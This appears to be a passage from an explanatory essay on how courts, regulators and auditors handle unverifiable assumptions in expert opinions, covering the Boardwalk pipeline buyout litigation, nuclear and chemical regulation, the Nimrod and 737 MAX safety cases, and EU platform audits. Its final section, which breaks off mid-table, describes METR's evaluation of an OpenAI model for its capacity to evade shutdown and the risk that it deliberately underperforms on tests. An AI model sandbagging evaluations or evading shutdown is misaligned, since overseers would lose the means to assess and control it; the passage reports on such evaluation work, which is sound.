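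A hypothetical example shows why the answer mattered. Suppose FERC allows a 10 per cent return to a pipeline with $1,000 million of investment, a deferred tax balance of $200 million, running costs of $100 million a year and a tax allowance of $15 million. The return is 10 per cent of $800 million (the investment minus the deferred tax balance), or $80 million. Adding the running costs and the tax allowance brings the yearly cost of service to $195 million.

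If FERC removes the allowance and changes nothing else, the cost of service falls by about 8 per cent, to $180 million. If the pipeline must also return the balance to its customers over 40 years, at $5 million a year, the cost of service falls by about 10 per cent in the first year. But if FERC lets the pipeline eliminate the balance, the pipeline earns its return on the full $1,000 million, and its cost of service rises to $200 million, more than it was with the allowance. Without knowing what FERC would do, a lawyer could not tell whether the maximum rate was likely to fall.

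The lawyers could not test this assumption when they began work, because FERC had not yet decided. Unlike with an earthquake rate, though, the answer was only months away. Boardwalk expected FERC to return to the subject at its meeting on 19 July.

Boardwalk's managers expected the proposal to do little harm. Ben Johnson, the executive in charge of rates, found that most customers paid negotiated or discounted rates, which a change in the maximum rate would barely affect. One of the three pipelines was protected from rate cases until May 2023. The managers drafted a press release telling investors that they expected no material effect on rates. Loews had reached the same view, but saying so in public would have made the buyout harder to justify. Loews changed the release to refer to revenues instead.

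### How the law firm reached its conclusion

Rosenwasser had by then joined the law firm Baker Botts, and Loews's general counsel, Marc Alpert, asked him whether he could give the opinion. Rosenwasser's partner Greg Wagner, whom he called "a true FERC expert", emailed Alpert a detailed explanation that the proposals were not final and would not affect Boardwalk's rates. Four minutes later, Alpert asked for a call, and Rosenwasser told him that "we're already there".

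Rosenwasser argued, in what Laster calls a syllogism, that FERC bases a pipeline's maximum rate on its cost of service, which includes the tax allowance. He concluded that removing the allowance lowers the cost of service and so has a material adverse effect on the maximum rate.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. A maximum rate changes only after a rate case, and the argument did not address whether anyone would bring one. FERC must also look at all of a pipeline's costs together and may not change a rate because of one item alone. The argument also left out the deferred taxes, which could have outweighed the lost allowance.

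Johnson then supplied figures and wrote in the accompanying email that his analysis would "get us where we need to go". He estimated that the three pipelines' costs of service would fall by 11.7 to 15.6 per cent. He assumed that the pipelines would have to return their deferred tax balances to customers over time. That was one plausible outcome, but Boardwalk was lobbying for the opposite one through its trade association.

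Barry Sullivan, a former FERC employee whom Baker Botts had hired to review Johnson's figures, said the figures were not a calculation of maximum rates. He later testified that the "indicative rate" they produced did not mean anything. Johnson had used five pages for each pipeline, while two of the pipelines had filed several hundred pages with FERC to support their existing rates. Sullivan also thought a rate case was unlikely for one pipeline, and that the possibility was too remote to mention for the other two.

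Rosenwasser decided that "reasonably likely" meant more likely than not. Laster listed four events that would all have to happen, each depending on the ones before it. If each were equally likely given the earlier ones, each would need a chance of more than 84 per cent, since 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. Baker Botts's partial answer was that pipelines last for decades, so a rate case that was unlikely soon might still come eventually. This makes the third event more probable, but it doesn't help predict what FERC would decide about deferred taxes.

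The firm's drafts show how it dealt with the missing rate case. On 4 April it assumed that the pipelines would bring rate cases themselves, although they had no reason to ask for lower rates. On 17 April it replaced this with the assumption that the pipelines would charge their customers the maximum rate. In the final version, Baker Botts assumed that every customer paid the maximum, though it knew that most did not. It also assumed that FERC would not amend the proposed policy. It did not mention deferred taxes, so a reader could have questioned both of these assumptions without learning that deferred taxes were also a problem.

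Boardwalk told FERC in its public comments that it "cannot correctly assess" the effect on its costs until FERC decided about deferred taxes. Rosenwasser underlined this passage in his copy but still sent Loews a preliminary opinion on 20 April. The final opinion, sent on 29 June, was substantially the same.

### Help from two more firms

Baker Botts was unsure how large a fall in rates had to be to count as material, and it looked for outside support. Rosenwasser told Srinivas Raju, of the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, that a FERC expert had predicted the pipelines' "top line" revenue would fall by roughly 12 to 16 per cent. The figures were actually Johnson's estimates of the change in the cost of service, and the expert, Sullivan, did not accept them as a forecast of rates. Raju answered that he would find it hard to call a permanent 12 per cent fall immaterial. His answer may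 well have been right for the question he was asked, but it was not evidence that any such fall was likely.

Loews had also hired a larger firm, Skadden, to advise whether the general partner should accept the Baker Botts opinion. Skadden's lawyers thought that a fall of 11 per cent was probably not material, and the firm's policy is not to give opinions on materiality. Baker Botts settled on "in excess of ten percent", a threshold that Johnson's figures for all three pipelines met. Mike Naeve, a Skadden partner and former FERC commissioner, stressed to Baker Botts that the likelihood of a rate case was crucial, and told a colleague that in Baker Botts's position he would prefer to wait for FERC.

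Skadden advised the Loews subsidiary in charge of the decision that finding Baker Botts's opinion acceptable would be "within the reasonable judgment" of that subsidiary. Skadden also stated that it had not done the analysis needed for the opinion.

Three firms had now contributed, but none had shown that rates were likely to fall. Baker Botts had given the opinion, and Skadden had answered the different and much easier question of whether that opinion was acceptable. Someone who knew only that Skadden had said yes might have thought that the two firms had independently reached the same conclusion.

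The general partner completed the buyout on 18 July 2018, paying $12.06 a unit, or about $1.5 billion in total. Within a day FERC issued its final decision. Partnerships would lose the automatic tax allowance but could argue for one in a rate case. Those that went without an allowance could eliminate their deferred tax balances. The changes had no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates. Wagner summarised the changes as "reducing the pipeline's exposure to rate reductions".

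Baker Botts's drafts and notes from before FERC's decision are stronger evidence against the firm than the decision itself. The decision alone does not prove that the firm acted badly, because an honest forecast can be wrong.

### Why the buyer did not have to pay

The investors sued, and the courts have ruled on the opinion and the buyer's protection in several rounds.

| Ruling | Did the lawyers give a valid opinion? | Who is protected? |
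|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2021 | No | Not the general partner, which owes about $690 million |
| Supreme Court, 2022 | Not decided | The general partner, which owes no damages |
| Trial court, 2024 | Laster leaves his findings in place but reads the 2022 ruling to mean that the buyout broke no contract | All the defendants |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | No | The general partner, but Loews may still be liable |

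In the first of these rulings, *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, Laster (2021) found the opinion "contrived". He held that Baker Botts had knowingly made unrealistic assumptions and reasoned backwards from the result Loews wanted. He therefore concluded that the condition for the buyout had not been met and that the general partner had broken the partnership agreement. He awarded the investors $689,827,343.38 plus interest.

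The general partner claimed a reliance defence under the partnership agreement, which protected it if it acted on the opinion of an adviser it reasonably believed to be competent in the matter. Laster rejected this because the general partner had knowingly taken part in producing the opinion and had been the "propulsive force" behind it. In his view, a client who shapes an adviser's conclusion cannot claim to have relied on it.

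The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in 2022, holding that the Loews subsidiary that had approved the opinion was the right body to do so and had reasonably relied on Skadden. Laster had held that a board on which four of the eight directors were outsiders should have decided whether to accept the opinion. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Baker Botts had acted in good faith.

That was enough because the partnership agreement required a court to presume "conclusively" that the general partner had acted in good faith if it had relied on a suitable expert. No evidence could rebut that presumption. Another clause excused the general partner from paying damages unless it had acted in bad faith or committed fraud or wilful misconduct. Skadden's advice therefore protected the general partner from owing about $690 million, although the advice contained almost no information about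 whether pipeline rates would fall.

Clients who rely on experts should have some protection because managers can't check every tax calculation or a dam's stability themselves. If they had to pay for every mistake their advisers made, they might avoid useful projects or stop asking for advice. But the protection is harder to justify when the client can choose which question the adviser answers. A client who doubts the first opinion could pay a second firm to say that accepting it would be reasonable, and would then have less reason to find out whether the first opinion is true.

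The 2022 decision has limited reach because the presumption came from Boardwalk's own partnership agreement. A dam owner facing a regulator could not give himself the same protection by writing it into a contract with his engineer. But investors who buy into a partnership with such a clause may be agreeing to it without noticing.

### An opinion has to stand on its own

On remand in 2024, Laster dismissed the investors' remaining claims. He was not certain what the Supreme Court had meant in its 2022 decision, but thought the most plausible reading was that the buyout had not broken the agreement. On 10 December 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to two, that he had misread the decision, which had settled only whether the general partner must pay damages.

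The majority then found that the partnership agreement contained two separate conditions, a valid opinion and the general partner's acceptance of it. Loews's side argued that once Skadden had found the opinion acceptable, it no longer mattered whether Baker Botts had given it in good faith. Traynor called this "an unacceptable end run" around an earlier Delaware decision. The opinion was supposed to give the investors some protection, which it could do only if it was valid without Skadden's support.

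The earlier decision, *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2016), concerned a merger that could go ahead only if the buyer's lawyers gave an opinion that part of it would be tax-free. The buyer no longer wanted the merger, so it gained when its lawyers said they could not give the opinion. The court asked whether that conclusion was the lawyers' honest judgement, reached by applying their independent expertise to the facts. In *Boardwalk* the client wanted its lawyers to give the opinion, and the majority applied the same standard. It added that the standard was consistent with lawyers' customary duty to give "a fair and objective opinion", even when the opinion affects people who are not their clients.

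Whether the lawyers met the standard depends on what they believed, so being wrong is not enough to breach it. When a premise is untestable, nobody can fault an adviser for not knowing the answer, but she can still be dishonest about how much she knows. The majority accepted Laster's finding that there were "too many known unknowns" for Baker Botts to believe in good faith that it could give the opinion before FERC's July meeting. On this view, an adviser who can't yet honestly support any conclusion has to decline or wait, even if the client will lose the opportunity.

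The majority relied on specific evidence of what the lawyers were thinking. Baker Botts had used real-world facts when they helped Loews and set them aside when they did not. Rosenwasser had an extra reason to strain for a favorable opinion, because he had drafted the clause and wanted it to work as his client expected. Another partner's notes contained the words "no effect–screw min", which the majority thought one could reasonably read as "screw minority", meaning the public investors. A note that short is open to other readings, so the drafts and Wagner's email are better evidence.

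The drafts are much stronger evidence than the general evidence of motive in the dispute over CERN's collider, because they record the choice of one assumption after another. But the public investors could not have seen them when the general partner bought their units in 2018. The drafts became available because the investors sued and the court heard four days of evidence. Laster also found that Rosenwasser had often not been a credible witness.

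### What the dissenting judges thought

Justice Abigail LeGrow, joined by Justice Karen Valihura, would have upheld the buyout. They agreed with the majority that the opinion had to meet a separate condition and that the test was whether the lawyers had acted in subjective good faith. But they thought Laster had applied a different test in practice, by deciding for himself what the clause meant and then treating Baker Botts's reading as a sign of bad faith. They acknowledged that the record was "far from perfect" for Loews's side, but they deferred to the firm's reading, as they thought proper, and found no bad faith.

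The disagreement depends partly on the phrase "maximum applicable rate". If it refers only to the ceiling FERC sets, it does not matter that most customers paid less, and some of the criticism of Baker Botts no longer applies. A Boardwalk executive took this view at the time, writing that if the test was the "real world effect, then we have an issue". The clause refers to the rate the company can charge, so this reading was at least arguable.

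But it does not make the whole argument sound. Even the ceiling can change only through a rate case, and FERC must consider deferred taxes when it sets a new ceiling. Laster wrote in 2024 that he had accepted Baker Botts's decision to look at maximum rates, and had criticised the firm for not following through on it. The dissenters are right that judges should not punish a lawyer for a debatable reading of a contract, but that concern is much weaker when the firm failed to consider things that mattered on its own reading.

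On appeal, the majority could overturn Laster's factual findings only if they were clearly wrong, and it accepted that the evidence sometimes allowed two views. Its decision therefore does not mean that every judge who heard these witnesses would have found bad faith.

*The Latest Bandera Decision*, a note written for members of a lawyers' committee, reports that past, present and incoming leaders of bar groups that specialise in legal opinions filed a brief supporting the standard. They asked the Supreme Court to confirm that a legal opinion has to be fair and objective. The note warns lawyers to be careful about making such an opinion a condition of a transaction, because the client may later press them to give it or refuse it.

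### What Loews may still owe

The 2025 decision did not restore the award against the general partner, which is still protected from paying the investors for breach of contract. The court also refused to let the investors recover the same money from the general partner under another name, such as a return of profits. But the Supreme Court sent their separate claim against Loews for tortious interference (wrongly causing someone else to break a contract) back to the trial court, and left open whether the agreement protects anyone other than the general partner.

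Loews (2025) responded that its process in 2018 had been appropriate, and that the court had resolved all the other remaining claims in its favour. The second point stopped being true on 20 January 2026, when the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that it had misunderstood one of the investors' claims and allowed them to argue that the buyout itself had unjustly enriched Loews (*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, 2026). The court did not revive their other claim, that Loews had lowered the price by announcing in April 2018 that it was considering a buyout.

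Laster has already indicated how he might decide the interference claim. In 2024 he concluded that the investors would win if the invalid opinion were a separate breach of contract. The Supreme Court has since held that it was a separate breach, but it declined to endorse the rest of his reasoning and told him to consider the claim afresh. Loews' *2025 Annual Report* describes the case as "potentially highly consequential". The highlights of Loews' third-quarter results, published on 2 November (Loews, 2026), mention no charge for it.

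If the investors win, the reliance defence will have protected the entity that formally bought the units but not its parent, Loews, which wanted the opinion. That would weaken the incentive to buy a second opinion, at least for a parent that might still have to pay. If the investors lose, Loews will keep the benefit of a purchase that depended on an invalid opinion.

### Telling readers what the opinion depends on

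Disputes over reliance begin after the harm is done, but disclosure rules can help earlier by letting the people affected see how much an adviser checked. When a company agrees to a takeover, it often pays an investment bank for a fairness opinion on whether the price is fair to shareholders. If the opinion will go to public shareholders, Rule 5150 of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, requires the bank to disclose whether its fee as an adviser depends on the deal going through and whether it independently verified the important information the company supplied.

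The rule does not require the bank to verify anything. The bank can disclose that it relied on the company's forecasts and still call the price fair. Shareholders then learn about this weakness but must decide for themselves how much to discount the opinion. Similar disclosure from Baker Botts would have helped Boardwalk's investors only if it had covered the deferred taxes and reached them before the buyout.

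Under auditing standards, financial auditors can't accept management's word in place of evidence. An auditor who can't obtain the evidence she needs must disclose this "scope limitation" in her report. She can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the matter she couldn't check. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, she must give a disclaimer, declining to express an opinion.

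Suppose the dam engineer worked under the same rule and the owner refused to let her drill into the concrete. If she lacked evidence only about a small outer wall, she could pass the rest of the dam and name the wall as an exception. She would have to decline to say whether the dam was safe if the missing evidence concerned the main structure. She could not write "I assume that the concrete is as strong as the owner's records show" in place of the evidence and then give a favourable conclusion.

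## How do regulators treat safety assessments supplied by the company they regulate?

American safety regulators can sometimes rely on an assumption where evidence is missing, which financial auditors can't do. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that radioactive waste would release nothing harmful once it was buried and sealed. No permanent repository for this waste existed, and nobody could verify how one would perform over the thousands of years the waste stays dangerous.

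### Why the court accepted an assumption of no leaks

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the opinion in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983) for all eight justices who took part. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider and disclose the environmental effects of major decisions. To avoid repeating the same study for every reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up a single table of the resources and pollution involved in making a reactor's fuel and disposing of its waste. The boards that licensed individual reactors had to use the table's figures, including a figure of zero for leaks from sealed waste.

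The assumption came from the Commission's own staff, not a power company, but it helped every company that applied for a licence. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged it. An appeals court agreed with the group because the boards had to ignore the uncertainty about leaks, so that uncertainty could never count against a reactor. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling.

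O'Connor relied first on what the Commission had disclosed. It had said that water might reach the waste through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, and had called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". Its staff had admitted in published reports that the long-term risks could not be rigorously verified. The staff had also modelled how contaminated water would spread from a failed repository, and found the consequences small.

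The Commission also used the assumption only to compare the costs and benefits of individual reactors, not to choose a burial site or a disposal method. It was separately examining whether anyone could dispose of the waste safely. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, argued that his colleagues should decide directly whether to license any reactors at all, instead of hiding the answer in a table of numbers. But even he found it "virtually inconceivable" that the table would change the decision on a particular reactor.

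Finally, the Commission had made a pessimistic assumption elsewhere in the table, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before the repository closed. O'Connor thought it reasonable to balance possible optimism about the sealed waste against this overestimate.

That argument is weaker than the other two. Suppose the pessimistic figure for gases adds 10 units of harm that will not happen, and a failed repository would cause 10,000 units. The overestimate makes up for the assumption of no leaks only if the chance of failure is below one in 1,000. The staff had reasons to think the chance was small, but nobody could verify it. A margin of safety in one part of a report can offset an untestable assumption in another only if someone can estimate how large an error the assumption might introduce.

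*Baltimore Gas* is also weaker support for the assumption than it first appears. NRDC had not challenged the Commission's view that a leak-free repository was the most likely outcome, so the justices did not have to decide whether it was. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent reactor fuel, so experience has not settled the question either.

### How far judges still defer to a regulator's predictions

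O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, rather than simple findings of fact. Judges therefore look least closely at the untestable assumptions. This is reasonable, because a judge can't predict how salt beds will behave in 5,000 years any better than the regulator can. But it means a court's approval is almost no evidence that the prediction is right. If a dam regulator adopted a figure of one in 100,000 for the yearly earthquake risk, a court would probably uphold it, but it might equally have upheld one in 1,000 if the regulator had chosen that figure and explained why.

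Judges owe this deference to the regulator, not to the company, but the distinction matters less when the regulator has no estimate of its own. If a dam owner picks an optimistic engineer, and the regulator's staff adopt that engineer's figure and give plausible reasons, the figure reaches the court with the regulator's authority behind it.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what an unclear statute means. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. For example, a judge would now decide what the word "safe" means in a law on dams, but would still normally accept the regulator's reasonable estimate of the earthquake risk.

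*Ohio v. EPA*, decided the same month, shows the limits of relying on this. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed an air-pollution plan for 23 states. Commenters warned that its analysis might not hold if some states dropped out, and courts later blocked the legal basis for including about half of them. The justices suspended the plan by five votes to four because the agency had probably failed to give that warning a reasoned answer. They did not find its assumption false. An agency can rely on an uncertain assumption, but it may lose in court if it ignores someone who has pointed out what depends on it.

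In 2025 the Supreme Court strengthened judicial deference to agencies' environmental reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) reports that the justices ruled 8–0 that courts owe agencies "substantial" deference when reviewing documents prepared under NEPA. An agency also need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one it is approving.

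According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), courts previously gave agencies extra deference on some NEPA questions, and the new ruling extends it to nearly all, including the scope of a study. The law professor Robert Glicksman (2025) objects, in the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that sweeping deference suddenly became a "bedrock principle". Mondaq is more favourable in its *Decision Alert*, and expects that companies can rely more confidently on an agency's factual findings.

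So courts are about as likely to uphold an American regulator's factual predictions as they were in 1983, and more likely to when the predictions appear in an environmental study. But NEPA only requires agencies to study harm, not to prevent it, and courts may defer less when a statute requires a finding that something is safe. Columbia Law School also suggests that ordinary review presumably still applies where a flawed study means the agency failed to consider every relevant factor or to explain its decision reasonably.

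### Who loses when the evidence runs out

When courts defer to a regulator, they help whichever side the regulator takes. A regulator that can't decide needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Two well-known cases about small doses of dangerous substances came out differently largely because the judges required regulators to prove different things.

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many industrial products, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had little direct evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

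The US Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit was more likely than not to present a significant risk. OSHA argued that this burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens answered that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could monitor workers' health afterwards to check whether it had set the limit too high. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, although a fourth agreed that OSHA could not require industry to prove that a safe level existed.

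Stevens said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. An industry witness had testified that, on the most cautious reading of the data, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death a year per 90,000 workers, or a risk of about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The industry's own upper estimate was about half the risk that Stevens thought might be significant. OSHA lost partly because it had rejected this estimate without making its own finding about the size of the risk. It adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after estimating the risk.

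OSHA had also banned skin contact with benzene without knowing how much of it passes through the skin. The only expert who testified about absorption said that a simple test could settle the question. The appeals court held that OSHA had to obtain the result before it made a whole industry change its methods. The Supreme Court did not need to decide that point, but the appeals court's approach is sensible, because a burden of proof is a reasonable way to deal with an assumption that can't be tested but a poor substitute for a simple test.

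The European case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed evidence from Denmark, which had already banned the additive, and found no immediate risk to public health there. The Council, which represents the EU's member governments, banned virginiamycin anyway in December 1998, and Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued.

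The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002 under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have established that it is real. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the authorities had to assess the science as thoroughly as they could and find sufficient indications of a risk. "Mere conjecture" was not enough, but they did not have to prove the risk or its seriousness. The judges accepted three scientific studies as adequate support and gave weight to the fact that resistance is practically irreversible once it has spread.

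The committee's opinion did not bind the Council, but an authority that rejects its scientists' opinion has to give specific reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds that the decision to ban a product belongs to the authority with political responsibility, not to the scientists. This division is useful because experts can estimate how likely a harm is, while people who answer to voters can decide how much of it is acceptable.

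The two cases differ less than their results suggest. Pfizer did not have to prove that virginiamycin was safe, and Stevens allowed OSHA to err on the side of protecting workers. But the European judges required weaker evidence than Stevens did, and each case would probably have gone the other way under the other's test. The benzene limit would have had a good chance before the European judges, because benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high doses and only the effect of low doses was in dispute. The virginiamycin ban would have been hard to defend under Stevens's test, because the authorities' own committee found the evidence insufficient.

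Requiring a harm to be more likely than not makes most sense if mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Suppose a ban would cost €100 million and the harm it prevents would cost €1 billion. On average, the ban is worth having if the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. A regulator who thinks the chance is 30 per cent should impose the ban, but couldn't if the chance had to be above 50 per cent. Stevens's test is more flexible, because it requires only that a significant risk be probable, and a small chance of death can be a significant risk. Even so, the regulator must be fairly sure of the size of the risk, which is difficult when the decisive premise can't be tested.

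None of this excuses a regulator who leaves a testable premise untested, as happened with two aircraft.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to fuel that probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct.

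Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft wrote the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The ministry both commissioned the work and operated the planes, so no outside regulator separated the people who needed a favourable answer from the people who gave it. BAE Systems also had its own interest in the result, since its predecessor companies had installed the duct and later the refuelling equipment. It was reviewing its own design, whereas American dam consultants may not review their own earlier work.

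Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the work was finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and later classified the fire risk as "Tolerable".

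Thirty years of flying is weak evidence of safety. If a fault destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average, there would still be a 55 per cent chance of 30 years without such a loss. The clean record would therefore be less than twice as likely if the fault did not exist. The relevant record was also much shorter, because British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, only 12 years before work on the safety case began. With the same fault, the chance of 12 years without a loss is 79 per cent, so those years are almost no evidence of whether the fault existed. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

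The belief that the Nimrod was safe was an unchecked assumption. Engineers could have examined where the fuel went when a tank overflowed and how close it came to the duct. Because BAE did not disclose the number of open hazards at the meetings, it looked like something only BAE could know. The ministry and QinetiQ could easily have found the number by reading the reports, but neither did.

QinetiQ's failure shows that adding an independent reviewer is not enough, since approval from a reviewer who has not read the report is no evidence of safety. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the decisive meeting, and was "fundamentally lax and compliant". The ministry's team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case.

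Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases in-house and calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a lecture to the nuclear industry, still warned against "paper safety" and safety cases that start from the conclusion. The new name may help a little. Moving the work in-house would not have been enough, because the ministry's own team called the fire risk tolerable. An independent authority for military airworthiness was a more promising reform, and was among the 80 of 84 recommendations that the ministry accepted, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

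### How quickly would pilots respond?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Two of the planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

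Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the danger acceptable because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing relied on a four-second response time, in line with FAA guidance.

Boeing used a flight simulator to test this assumption, but the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that it had not simulated the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS. Pilots in the simulator saw the nose go down, but they did not also have to deal with the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the faulty sensor produced in the accidents. To test the assumption under those conditions, Boeing would have had to simulate the whole failure with ordinary airline pilots.

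Boeing also had evidence that it did not share with the FAA. The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and described the result as catastrophic. A single slow response does not show how a typical pilot would react, and Boeing later changed the system. But a test pilot should be faster than most, so the result was a strong reason to run a larger trial. The FAA could not ask for one because it did not know about the session.

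According to the committee, some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did know about it. They had the information that QinetiQ never read, but they worked for the company that stood to lose if they passed it on. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. This duty makes it riskier for a company to hide a bad test, but it doesn't help if the company never runs the test. Regulators therefore also need to ask which conditions a simulation left out.

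### Company-paid audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society, such as harm to children or elections.

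The company chooses and pays its auditor. The Act limits this dependence in three ways. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after it. The same firm may not carry out these audits for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result. A similar limit on consecutive years did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest, and the Act does not require the random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements that helped there.

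The Act does more to secure access. A platform must give its auditor all relevant data, let her into its premises and answer her questions, and it may not obstruct or unduly influence her. If the platform complies, the auditor can test many assumptions that depend on information the platform holds. For example, if a platform claims that it removes most reported threats within a day, the auditor can draw a random sample of reports and check when the platform dealt with each one.

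The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. Under more detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2023, the auditor must reach conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", a financial auditing term for a high but not absolute degree of confidence.

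None of the three opinions means "I could not tell". If the auditor can't examine something or reach an opinion on it, Article 37 requires the audit report to explain the circumstances and reasons. This resembles the financial auditor's duty to disclose a scope limitation, but a reader who looks only for "positive" or "negative" may miss the explanation. A regulator should hold a missing opinion against a company that failed to keep the necessary records, but if no method exists for measuring what the auditor was supposed to assess, the gap is not evidence for or against the company.

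Some of the most important claims are of this second kind. A platform may say that its recommendations do not make elections less fair. An auditor can confirm that the platform studied the question, that qualified people did the work and that managers read the results, but she has no control group of voters who live in the same country without the platform. Her positive opinion would mean that the company followed a careful procedure, which is worth knowing, but it would not show that elections are unharmed. The company also gives her the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance, so she has to decide whether they are demanding enough as well as whether the company met them.

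A platform must publish its audit within three months of receiving it, together with its own risk assessment and its response to the auditor's recommendations, so it can't hold back an unfavourable audit as a dam owner might hold back an unfavourable report. It may cut confidential material from the public version, but must send the full version to the Commission and the national regulator. The Commission can therefore read the passages cut from the public version, including any that explain why the auditor couldn't verify something.

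The Commission does not have to accept the auditor's verdict. It can demand data, inspect a company's premises and ask for explanations of its algorithms. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks and for failing to give the public and researchers enough access to information. The Commission had opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports were published.

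## What do AI safety assessments assume, and who has checked?

Outsiders who assess the most capable AI models have mostly had to negotiate for access, whereas the auditor of a large online platform in the EU has a legal right to the platform's data. Where AI assessors lack access, they often rely on what the developer tells them. Many of the published assessments come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR lists much of what it takes on trust, so readers can examine these assumptions one by one.

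### Nine assurances from OpenAI

In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR judged it unlikely that this model, or any that OpenAI might develop over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could obtain the resources to run without human help and evade attempts to shut it down.

METR's main evidence was the model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR estimated this at about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the growth in time horizon across OpenAI's earlier models and, on pessimistic assumptions, reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It took 20 hours as its upper limit and thought even this would be too short for either danger.

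These figures would be weak evidence of the model's abilities if it had deliberately underperformed, or if OpenAI had better tools for eliciting those abilities. METR therefore sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes this method as new in its evaluation of GPT-5 earlier that year. The answers are OpenAI's own assurances, and METR stated that it had assumed they were true without independently verifying them. METR did not sort the answers by whether anyone could check them, but most of them clearly depend on information that OpenAI holds.

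| What OpenAI told METR | Kind of assumption | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
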